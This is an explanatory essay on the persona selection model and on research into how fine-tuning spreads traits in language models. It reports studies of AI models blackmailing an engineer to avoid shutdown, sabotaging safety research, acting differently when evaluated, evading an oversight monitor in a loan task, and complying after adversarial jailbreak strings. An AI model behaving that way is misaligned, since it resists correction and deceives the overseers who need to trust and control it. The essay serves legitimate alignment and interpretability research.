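A developer who finds that an assistant abandons correct answers will probably train it to stand by them. The training examples can cover only a few subjects, so the developer needs to know how the training will affect the assistant's behaviour in other situations. An assistant that learns to defend correct answers in chemistry might also defend them in history, or it might stop admitting its mistakes.

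When people use character to predict what someone will do, they see the person do one thing, decide what sort of person would do it, and expect other behaviour to match. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue that the same reasoning predicts what training does to a language model.

In their view, a network that learns to predict text has to model the people who write it and appear in it. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. A plausible ending depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see.

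Marks and colleagues claim no originality for this. They credit Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both published versions in 2022, as well as Shanahan and colleagues' work on role-play and later essays by Steven Byrnes and the blogger nostalgebraist. Their own contribution is to name the idea, collect the evidence for it and state it as a rule for forecasting the effects of training:

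1. Take a training example, which consists of a prompt and a reply.
2. Ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt.
3. Expect the Assistant to become more like that character, including in ways that the example doesn't touch on.

Suppose the training examples show an assistant giving a correct boiling point, then taking it back as soon as a user objects. Someone who does that probably cares more about being agreeable than about being right. The rule therefore predicts that the Assistant will also start praising users' bad poems.

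### Insecure code

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it, they took several finished models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on a small dataset of replies containing code with security holes. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and did not appear when the training code was secure.

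Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports, with 168 prompts on other subjects and sampled eight replies to each prompt. The medical model gave misaligned replies 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

To see how the rule accounts for this, it helps to treat training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Bayes' rule then gives:

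P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | prompt, character)

Suppose that before the training, the Assistant is a careful helper with probability 98.9%, a careless one with probability 1% and a malicious one with probability 0.1%, and that these three would leave an unexplained security hole in 1%, 30% and 90% of their programs. After one insecure program, the probability of malice rises from 0.1% to 6.5%. After two it is 45%, and after ten it is above 99.9%. Carelessness is more likely than malice at first, but malice overtakes it because a malicious programmer leaves holes more consistently.

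This calculation predicts the right direction of change but greatly overestimates its size. Fine-tuning datasets usually contain thousands of examples, yet the three models above still behaved acceptably in at least about two-thirds of their replies. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence is too weak to support the strict claim that fine-tuning is Bayesian updating. One difficulty is that a character who is malicious only when writing code fits the training examples just as well as one who is malicious in general. Bayes' rule doesn't specify how likely the narrow character was before fine-tuning, so it can't determine how far the malice should spread.

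The explanation also came after the result. If the models had stayed friendly, a supporter of the rule could have said that most insecure code comes from people who are in a hurry or never learned better, so the Assistant had merely become a worse programmer. A decent objection is that the answers in the training data put undisclosed security holes in code a user had asked for, and honest mistakes seldom look like that thousands of times over. But this objection would be more convincing if someone had written it down before the experiment.

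Marks and colleagues describe a related result, in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Someone who uses the old names is much more likely than other writers to be living in the nineteenth century. It is harder here to think of a character who would make the opposite result look natural.

### Asking for the bad code

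The most informative variation keeps the same insecure code but changes the training prompt so that the user explicitly asks for it. The model still learns to write insecure code but does not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues had already seen the same result when they presented the code as educational, and other researchers later turned it into a technique called inoculation prompting.

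When a user requests a security hole, even a careful helper will write one, so all three characters in the calculation above give that reply with similar probability. The reply is therefore weak evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising the child for real bullying teaches bullying.

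Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, reports the same pattern for cheating. Claude models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts asked for the cheating, the models did not express this desire.

These results count against a crude mechanical rule, that training on harmful text makes all of a model's text more harmful, because the harmful text is nearly the same in both conditions. They are weaker evidence against a better rule, that a model ties new behaviour to distinctive words in the training prompts and shows less of it when those words are missing. A request for insecure code gives the model an excuse to write it, but also adds distinctive words to the prompt. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding equally distinctive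 words that provide no excuse. If the misalignment still spread, the excuse would explain the difference between the conditions, as the persona account implies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) combines the two ideas, and examines how the persona that the training context evokes, compared with the model's default one, determines how far a behaviour spreads.

### Forecasting how far a trait will spread

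A developer often needs an amount as well as a direction. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, and measured how often each resulting model showed the trait in the subject it had trained on and in others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell close to a line:

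Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ is a transformation based on the normal distribution that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slope β describes how strongly a change in the training subject carries over to the other subject. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the other would rise to 54%.

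Roughly the same line fitted different models, so Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to four of the models and predicted the fifth. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in the other subjects for flattery, and 67% for unsafe advice. Unlike the explanation of emergent misalignment, these are predictions about models left out of the fit. Making them requires a measurement and a line, but no view about character.

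The character rule fits the results for flattery, which spread between subjects almost one for one. Someone who flatters people about their legal problems presumably flatters them about their money too. The rule fits the results for unsafe advice less well. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers of the network, unsafe medical advice carried over to do-it-yourself advice with a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave a shallower slope for all ten pairs of subjects, so a model that had learned the unsafe behaviour well in one subject showed less of it in the other.

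The prompts and replies were the same in both cases, so they were equally good evidence of a reckless character. An observer who considers only what sort of character would give those replies must predict that the behaviour will spread equally in both cases. A developer who wants to contain a behaviour can therefore use a fact about layers that they would not have inferred from the Assistant's personality.

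### Training on descriptions

Models can also acquire a trait from documents that only describe an assistant, rather than from example replies. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of an assistant doing so. Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (labels for the kind of data each part of a program handles) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

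These documents contain no replies to prompts, so the three-step rule doesn't quite apply. Marks and colleagues extend it by treating a description as another source of evidence about the Assistant, much as a person might learn about a new colleague from what others say before meeting them. This explanation also came after the results.

If the Assistant is an AI character, the network may base it on the AIs in its training text, many of which are villains. Text about misbehaving AIs might therefore make models misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, and they credit essays by janus, nostalgebraist and others with inspiring their interest and parts of their design. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out.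 The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. For one version, the AIs in these documents behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other they behaved well.

The test consisted of 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the situations and none for the rest, to check that the models had learned more than the particular answers. The base models chose the bad action this often:

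| Training text | Situations with matching documents | Situations without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new situations, as the persona account predicts, while stories of bad behaviour had only a small effect that did not carry over. Perhaps the ordinary text already contained so many bad AIs that a few more made little difference, although Tice and colleagues did not test this.

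They then gave all four models identical post-training. The model trained on good stories kept most of its advantage. With a system prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad stories now also behaved better than the ordinary one. Marks and colleagues summarise the study as showing that descriptions of malign AIs lead to a more malign assistant after post-training, but the opposite happened in the main comparison. Some of the harm did persist when Tice and colleagues added the bad stories only late in training. To explain the main result, they suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to remove. That is a plausible account of how the network learns, but we would not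 have predicted the result by thinking of the model as a character.

The good stories also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. Choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task, which models of this size cannot attempt.

### Examples of good behaviour, with and without reasons

Anthropic has used similar methods on much more capable models. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to prevent this. In their tests for blackmail, sabotaging a competitor's research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

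Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant facing similar dilemmas and doing nothing wrong, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the assistant also explained its values and why it was declining. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted to do anything. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial, because the rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written account of Claude's intended character.

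The persona rule can explain this pattern. Almost any character would refuse to frame a colleague for a crime, so a bare refusal is weak evidence about who the Assistant is, whereas a good explanation rules out many characters. The same reasoning suggests why training on a few thousand insecure programs can do so much damage. The Assistant already seems decent, so bad behaviour is more surprising than good and therefore stronger evidence about its character. But Kutasov and colleagues call the success of the advice conversations surprising, so they evidently didn't foresee it. They did later expect documents about Claude's intended character to help, and gave their reasons. Together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, the documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in another set of models.

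One of their findings has little to do with character. In ordinary safety training, a user makes a harmful request in a chat. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools to this training, and behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the assistant never needed the tools. An assistant that refuses a harmful request shows much the same character whether or not it has tools it doesn't use. A mechanical explanation is more natural here, because the dilemmas involve tools and the additions made the training prompts more like them.

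The effect of training also varied by situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on documents about Claude's character, a model could answer "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?"

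Lindsey (December 2026), one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He gives no numbers for this general judgement, but it draws on more recent models than the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, and on Anthropic's experience of training them. His judgement is hard to reconcile with the third step of the rule, which is to expect changes in behaviour that the example doesn't involve. A developer who trains an assistant to defend its answers in chemistry can use the rule to guess what else might change, but should not assume that anything else has changed.

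### A trait hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a kind of generalisation that character doesn't explain at all, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
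3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student becomes more likely to name the cat. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes mainly when the teacher and the student started as the same model.

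Under the persona rule, training a model to answer "145, 267, 389" with "412, 533, 654" should leave the Assistant as it was, because any sort of character might give that reply. A student with a different base model usually doesn't detect traces of a cat lover in such numbers. This counts against a defence that supporters of the rule could offer, that the network detects traces people can't see, because a different student should then detect them too, at least if it is equally capable.

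Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Let the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and suppose that training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T, which gives it the trait. For a given input, let J describe how much the network's output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by:

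Δ_S = ε JᵀJΔ_T

where ε is a small positive number. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two movements together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = ε |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired the trait through a step that improved its fit to some examples about cats, the student's step will also improve the student's fit to those examples or leave it unchanged.

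A network with two parameters can illustrate the effect. Suppose both parameters influence the numbers the network writes, and the second also controls its preference for cats. If the teacher's training raised only the second parameter, the teacher's numbers would shift slightly. Training a student with the same starting point to copy those numbers adjusts every parameter that influences them, so it raises the second parameter and the student's preference for cats. In a network with a different starting point, the parameters that influence the numbers may have nothing to do with cats.

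The theorem covers one small training step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. Real students take many steps and learn from sampled text, and in the procedure above the teacher got its trait from a prompt. Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Add-ons that were too small or too large transmitted little of the trait. The theorem doesn't predict these results, but it doesn't rule them out either, because the student may move towards the teacher by too little to notice.

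The effect also depended on the wording of the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using the standard prompt of the model Qwen, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies, up from 9% before training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%. For cats and eagles, switching on the add-on only while the network processed the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect. A person's love of wolves wouldn't depend on whether anyone used their name. Claude's behaviour in the dilemmas also depended on its name, so a defender of the persona account could say that the name selects the character, but they would still have to explain how the character learned about wolves from a list of numbers.

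### Whether the network has aims of its own

Failures like these show that the persona account does not fully explain training. Marks and colleagues are more concerned with whether it fully explains an assistant's aims. They ask whether someone who knew everything about the Assistant's goals and beliefs could still be surprised by the system pursuing something else.

They describe a range of possible answers. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. People who hold this second view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

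An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If a company trains a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch to a character the user likes better. None of the characters would want to keep anyone talking, but the system as a whole would reliably do it. Deception could work the same way. If a developer trains a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the network could write as a character who knows about the Games and lies, or it could switch to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would still mislead the user.

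There are reasons to expect that the Assistant character accounts for most of an AI assistant's goals. Base models can already write goal-directed characters, so adapting one is probably easier than building a new source of goals. But networks have learned from scratch to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, without human characters to copy, so training can produce purposeful behaviour in other ways. Longer post-training makes this more likely. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but they think it could.

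Text outside the chat format provides some evidence about whether a model contains a shoggoth, a hidden agent with steady goals, because the Assistant isn't supposed to be speaking there. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message. The model continued them as part of a computer file, much as a base model would. A shoggoth would be more likely to leave some trace of its goals in such text, so this result counts against one, but only slightly, because continuing a file may offer such an agent nothing worth pursuing.

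Another test used a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant should solve a probability problem about dice, and if it lands tails, it should help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It favoured the more agreeable task across many versions of the test, including those that swapped heads and tails, while its base model gave the two results about equal chances.

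The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced a sentence that belonged to the user. This is evidence against the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which the network only predicts what each speaker would plausibly say. It isn't good evidence of a separate agent, because the preferences were the Assistant's own. Post-training may have made the Assistant's traits more common in everything the network writes.

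Showing that a model has a separate aim would take different evidence. Researchers could have the model write in the voices of many characters with conflicting goals, and check whether events keep turning out in a way that no character, including the Assistant, has reason to want. The base model would have to lack this tendency, because otherwise it could just be a habit learned from the training text. The researchers could then block the usual route to that outcome. A model with an aim should find another route, rather than carry on as before out of habit.

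Such a test works only if the aim shows up in what the model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their work without writing it out, researchers will increasingly have to look for aims in the network's activations.

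## Evidence from errors and from inside the network

A model's mistakes can reveal something about how it works even to people who can't see its activations. We usually explain a person's mistake by a false belief or a lapse of attention, but some of language models' mistakes fit neither explanation. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model checked the sum in its hidden reasoning and found it correct, but it began its reply by calling the equation incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion.

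This reply is hard to explain with a belief and a goal. If the model believed the equation and wanted to be accurate, it had no reason to deny it, and if it wanted to mislead the user, it had no reason to correct itself a line later. Marks and colleagues think the model has a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. This mechanical rule predicts how the reply starts better than the model's knowledge of arithmetic does.

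### Tokens and familiar text

Counting letters is hard for a language model partly because of tokenisation, which splits text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a code number. "Strawberry", for example, might be split into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three numbers and no letters. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text how each token is spelt, much as someone who learned English only by ear would have to learn which words have double letters.

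This explanation predicts that the model will count better if the user types the word with a space between the letters, because each letter then usually becomes a separate token. Folk psychology doesn't predict this, because the model's beliefs about strawberries and its wish to be right are the same in both cases.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) think developers chose tokens that are meaningful pieces of text partly because splitting text this way feels natural to people. Another reason is efficiency, since longer tokens mean fewer steps of computation. But these tokens make models sensitive to spelling mistakes and encode some languages less compactly than others. Researchers have had promising results with networks that process text as individual bytes instead.

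Other errors depend on how common the text is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 was worse at counting 29 letters than 30. GPT-4 also decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the steps are the same for both. McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, an early OpenAI model that reasoned before answering. It did much better overall, but it still did better when the answer was likely, and it wrote less reasoning in those cases.

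Familiar text may also explain the error about 9.11. In software version numbers and biblical references, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Schoolchildren make the same mistake when they treat the digits after the point as a whole number, so a teacher might predict it from a pupil who doesn't yet understand decimals. But folk psychology doesn't predict it from someone who can do advanced mathematics.

### Blaming the author

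Marks and colleagues defend the persona account by comparing the network to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50 °C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. The number may also have nothing to do with the character, for instance if the author is using it to send a coded message. They argue that only this third kind of explanation would count against the persona account. When an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the second explanation applies, because the character is supposed to be competent but the network can't write a character who spells better than it does.

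This reply is convincing for letter counting, because tokenisation gives a separate reason to think the network lacks the skill. It doesn't work for 3 + 5 = 8, because the network had just got the sum right. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest instead that the network treats the Assistant both as someone knowledgeable and as someone who says "No" to such questions, perhaps suspecting a trick, and fails to reconcile the two.

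Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. No plausible character would become more willing to help a criminal after reading such a string, so the effect needs an explanation other than the character's psychology. Marks and colleagues suggest that the string interferes with the network itself, much as getting an author drunk would change what the characters do.

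Each explanation is possible, but together they could be used to explain away almost any behaviour that doesn't look human. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof raised the same problem for desires, because any desire is consistent with any action if we assume the right failings in the agent. The reply can be refuted only if researchers measure the network's skill separately from the Assistant's performance. They could give the network the same problem as a line in a worksheet, or have it write as a different character. If the network succeeds there but the Assistant keeps failing, and nothing in training suggests that the Assistant should fail, the author's lack of skill can't be the explanation.

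Marks and colleagues accept that their account predicts what a model attempts, and that the model's abilities limit what it achieves. A user can therefore reasonably think about an assistant's character to predict whether it will try to answer honestly, but has to know about the network to predict whether the answer will be right.

### How Claude adds

Another way to separate skill from performance is to trace the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because single units in the network often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million features, substitute units that are rarely active and often correspond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features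 influenced which others. They then suppressed or boosted the features in the original network to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In a simple case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the whole phrase, but the graph included both a shortcut of this kind and a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

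They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two main routes at the same time. One estimated the answer as about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The estimate can be off by almost 5, because any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

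But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. The likely reason is that it learned to add by having to predict the answers to sums, and learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation. This accounts for the mismatch better than lying or misremembering, which someone who treats the model as a person might suspect.

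A user who assumes that the model can add and wants to be right will correctly predict that it will answer 95. They can also predict that it will use 95 in the next step of a longer problem, and how it will explain its answer to a child. Tracing the features would be a very slow way to make these predictions. But the user would be wrong to treat the explanation as a report of how the model got the answer.

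The mechanistic account also suggests which mistakes to look for. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry the 1 will get 85. A model whose estimate is badly wrong could get 85 or 105, so answers that are ten too high would be evidence for the parallel routes. This applies to answers given without written working. If the model writes out each step before it answers, it can use those steps, and its description of its method may be more accurate.

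### Finding a character trait in the activations

A network that doesn't add the way people do may still represent character in ways that people would recognise. Marks and colleagues describe several studies that found such representations.

Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for what they called persona vectors. To find one for flattery, a researcher tells a model to flatter users, records its activations as it replies, and then does the same after telling it to be frank. The vector is the difference between the averages:

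v = average of h when flattering − average of h when frank

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network. Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for frank ones. The vector would be (2, 0), and a researcher could use the first number alone to judge how flattering a new reply was likely to be. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

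A difference between averages shows only a correlation. Flattering replies might contain more exclamation marks, for example, and the vector might represent those. To test this, researchers steer the model by adding some multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes:

new h = h + αv

If v represents exclamation marks, a positive α should produce a more excited but equally honest review of a bad poem. If v represents flattery, a positive α should produce more praise and a negative α a franker review. Chen and colleagues found that their vectors for flattery, "evil" and a tendency to make things up caused the corresponding behaviour. They also found that instructions, examples in the conversation and training data could shift a model along the same vectors. A trait word can therefore summarise the effects of several causes, as it does for people.

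Miles Wang and colleagues searched for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared the model before and after training on bad examples to see which features had become more active. One of these features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The model behaved worse when they boosted it and better when they suppressed it. In ordinary text, it was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

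The feature helps to answer an objection from the training experiments, that supporters of the persona account explained emergent misalignment only after seeing it. It is separate evidence that the network was using something it had learned about bad characters, but it doesn't show how far the misbehaviour will spread.

Christina Lu and colleagues studied the Assistant as a whole by comparing a model's activations when it spoke as the Assistant with its activations when it played many other characters. They found a main direction separating the Assistant from the other characters, which they named the Assistant Axis. Characters who were helpful professionals were near the Assistant's end. When the researchers steered models the other way, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. The same axis already existed in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful human characters.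 Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's end without any steering, and it then behaved less like the Assistant. A developer could use the axis to detect drift towards a character like Aura before the model identified itself as that character.

Steering is good evidence that a direction can cause a behaviour, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because strong steering may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Removing the direction when the behaviour arose without steering is more informative. Wang and colleagues did this when they suppressed the toxic persona feature.

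Researchers also tend to find traits that they already have words for. Marks and colleagues note that features carried over from the first phase of training may be easier to interpret than any that post-training creates, which would make models look more humanlike than they are. Some of the familiar features are not human ones, though. In ordinary conversations with the Assistant, researchers have found active features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and for video game characters.

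A more basic worry is that these methods can find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for chance results. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. To test a persona vector for flattery, a researcher could steer the model with random vectors of the same length and check that they don't also make it flatter people.

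### When a representation counts as a belief

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise in what a model writes, but beliefs are harder to study because a model can write something it doesn't believe. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note that economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a way for the network to mark a sentence as true or false and use that mark when generating text.

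Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small program that receives a model's activations but not the text. They run the model on many sentences labelled true or false and train the probe to predict the labels. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true.

A successful probe needn't have found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for that. Applied to the boiling point of ethanol, they are:

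- **Accuracy:** the network should generally mark true sentences as true, including the one that gives 78 °C.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "ethanol boils at 78 °C" as true, it should mark the denial as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of mark should work for history and geography as well as chemistry.
- **Use:** the mark should affect what the model writes, so that changing it changes the answer.

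A representation can meet each standard by degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell failed on coherence. They had trained it on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it couldn't handle negated ones. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two directions related to truth in the activations. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. One direction follows t, and the other follows t × p. In affirmative sentences these are always equal, so a probe trained only on those has no way to tell them apart and may simply add them:

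| Sentence | t | t × p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol boils at 78 °C | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Ethanol boils at 20 °C | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Ethanol does not boil at 20 °C | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ethanol does not boil at 78 °C | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe works perfectly on the first two sentences and can't distinguish the last two at all. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can learn to use only the direction that follows t. Marks and Tegmark also found that large enough models represent truth in a way that carries over between sets of sentences, and that changing a model's activations could make it treat a false statement as true. The evidence for accuracy and uniformity is therefore fairly good, but Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on use is unclear.

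In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue that even a representation that meets all four standards might not be a belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A builder who believes a plank would probably hold may still accept that it is too weak to stand on, because a mistake would be dangerous. This acceptance guides the builder's actions and fits with other things the builder accepts, as a belief would. We can tell acceptance from belief by changing the stakes. If a mistake were no longer dangerous, the builder would stop treating the plank as weak, even though the evidence had not changed.

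A probe trained on true and false sentences can't make this distinction. It may also be detecting something that only correlates with truth in those sentences, such as what most experts believe. Results also depend heavily on which concept researchers look for. In networks that play the board game Othello, looking for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from looking for "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should study behaviour in many settings, varying the evidence and the stakes, and also use tools that examine the network's internals.

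Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside the network partly because behaviour seemed to offer so little evidence. That reason has weakened since 2024, because behavioural tests such as Smolin and Wilder's can now predict many of a capable model's decisions from an estimate of its belief. But researchers need both approaches. They can test the standard of use only by changing the representation and observing what the model does, and behaviour alone can't show whether a model that keeps giving a false answer also represents the true one.

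### Telling deception from reflex

A representation of truth would be especially useful for catching a model that deceives its users. But to test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples.

One reason is that behaviour can mislead without anyone intending it to. A stick insect's body fools birds. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. We could test whether the dog is bluffing by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining as before, it is probably acting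 from habit.

Smith and colleagues think many examples of deceptive AI resemble the dog. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for another instance of itself, which decided who got a loan. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. The transcripts look the same whether the model was planning to get round the monitor or had just acquired a habit of being harsher about some people.

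An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how internal evidence can help. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions and got every one right. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, it got only 48.1% right, about what random guessing would produce. Someone who knew the answers and wanted to mislead would choose the wrong option nearly every time, so this score doesn't fit well with the idea that the model was deliberately giving dangerous people false information.

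The researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with a feature for refusal, which stopped the network from attending to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. The mechanism looks more like a reflex than deliberate deception, though a short mechanism doesn't rule out that the network also represented the user's beliefs. Either way, the finding identifies something developers can change.

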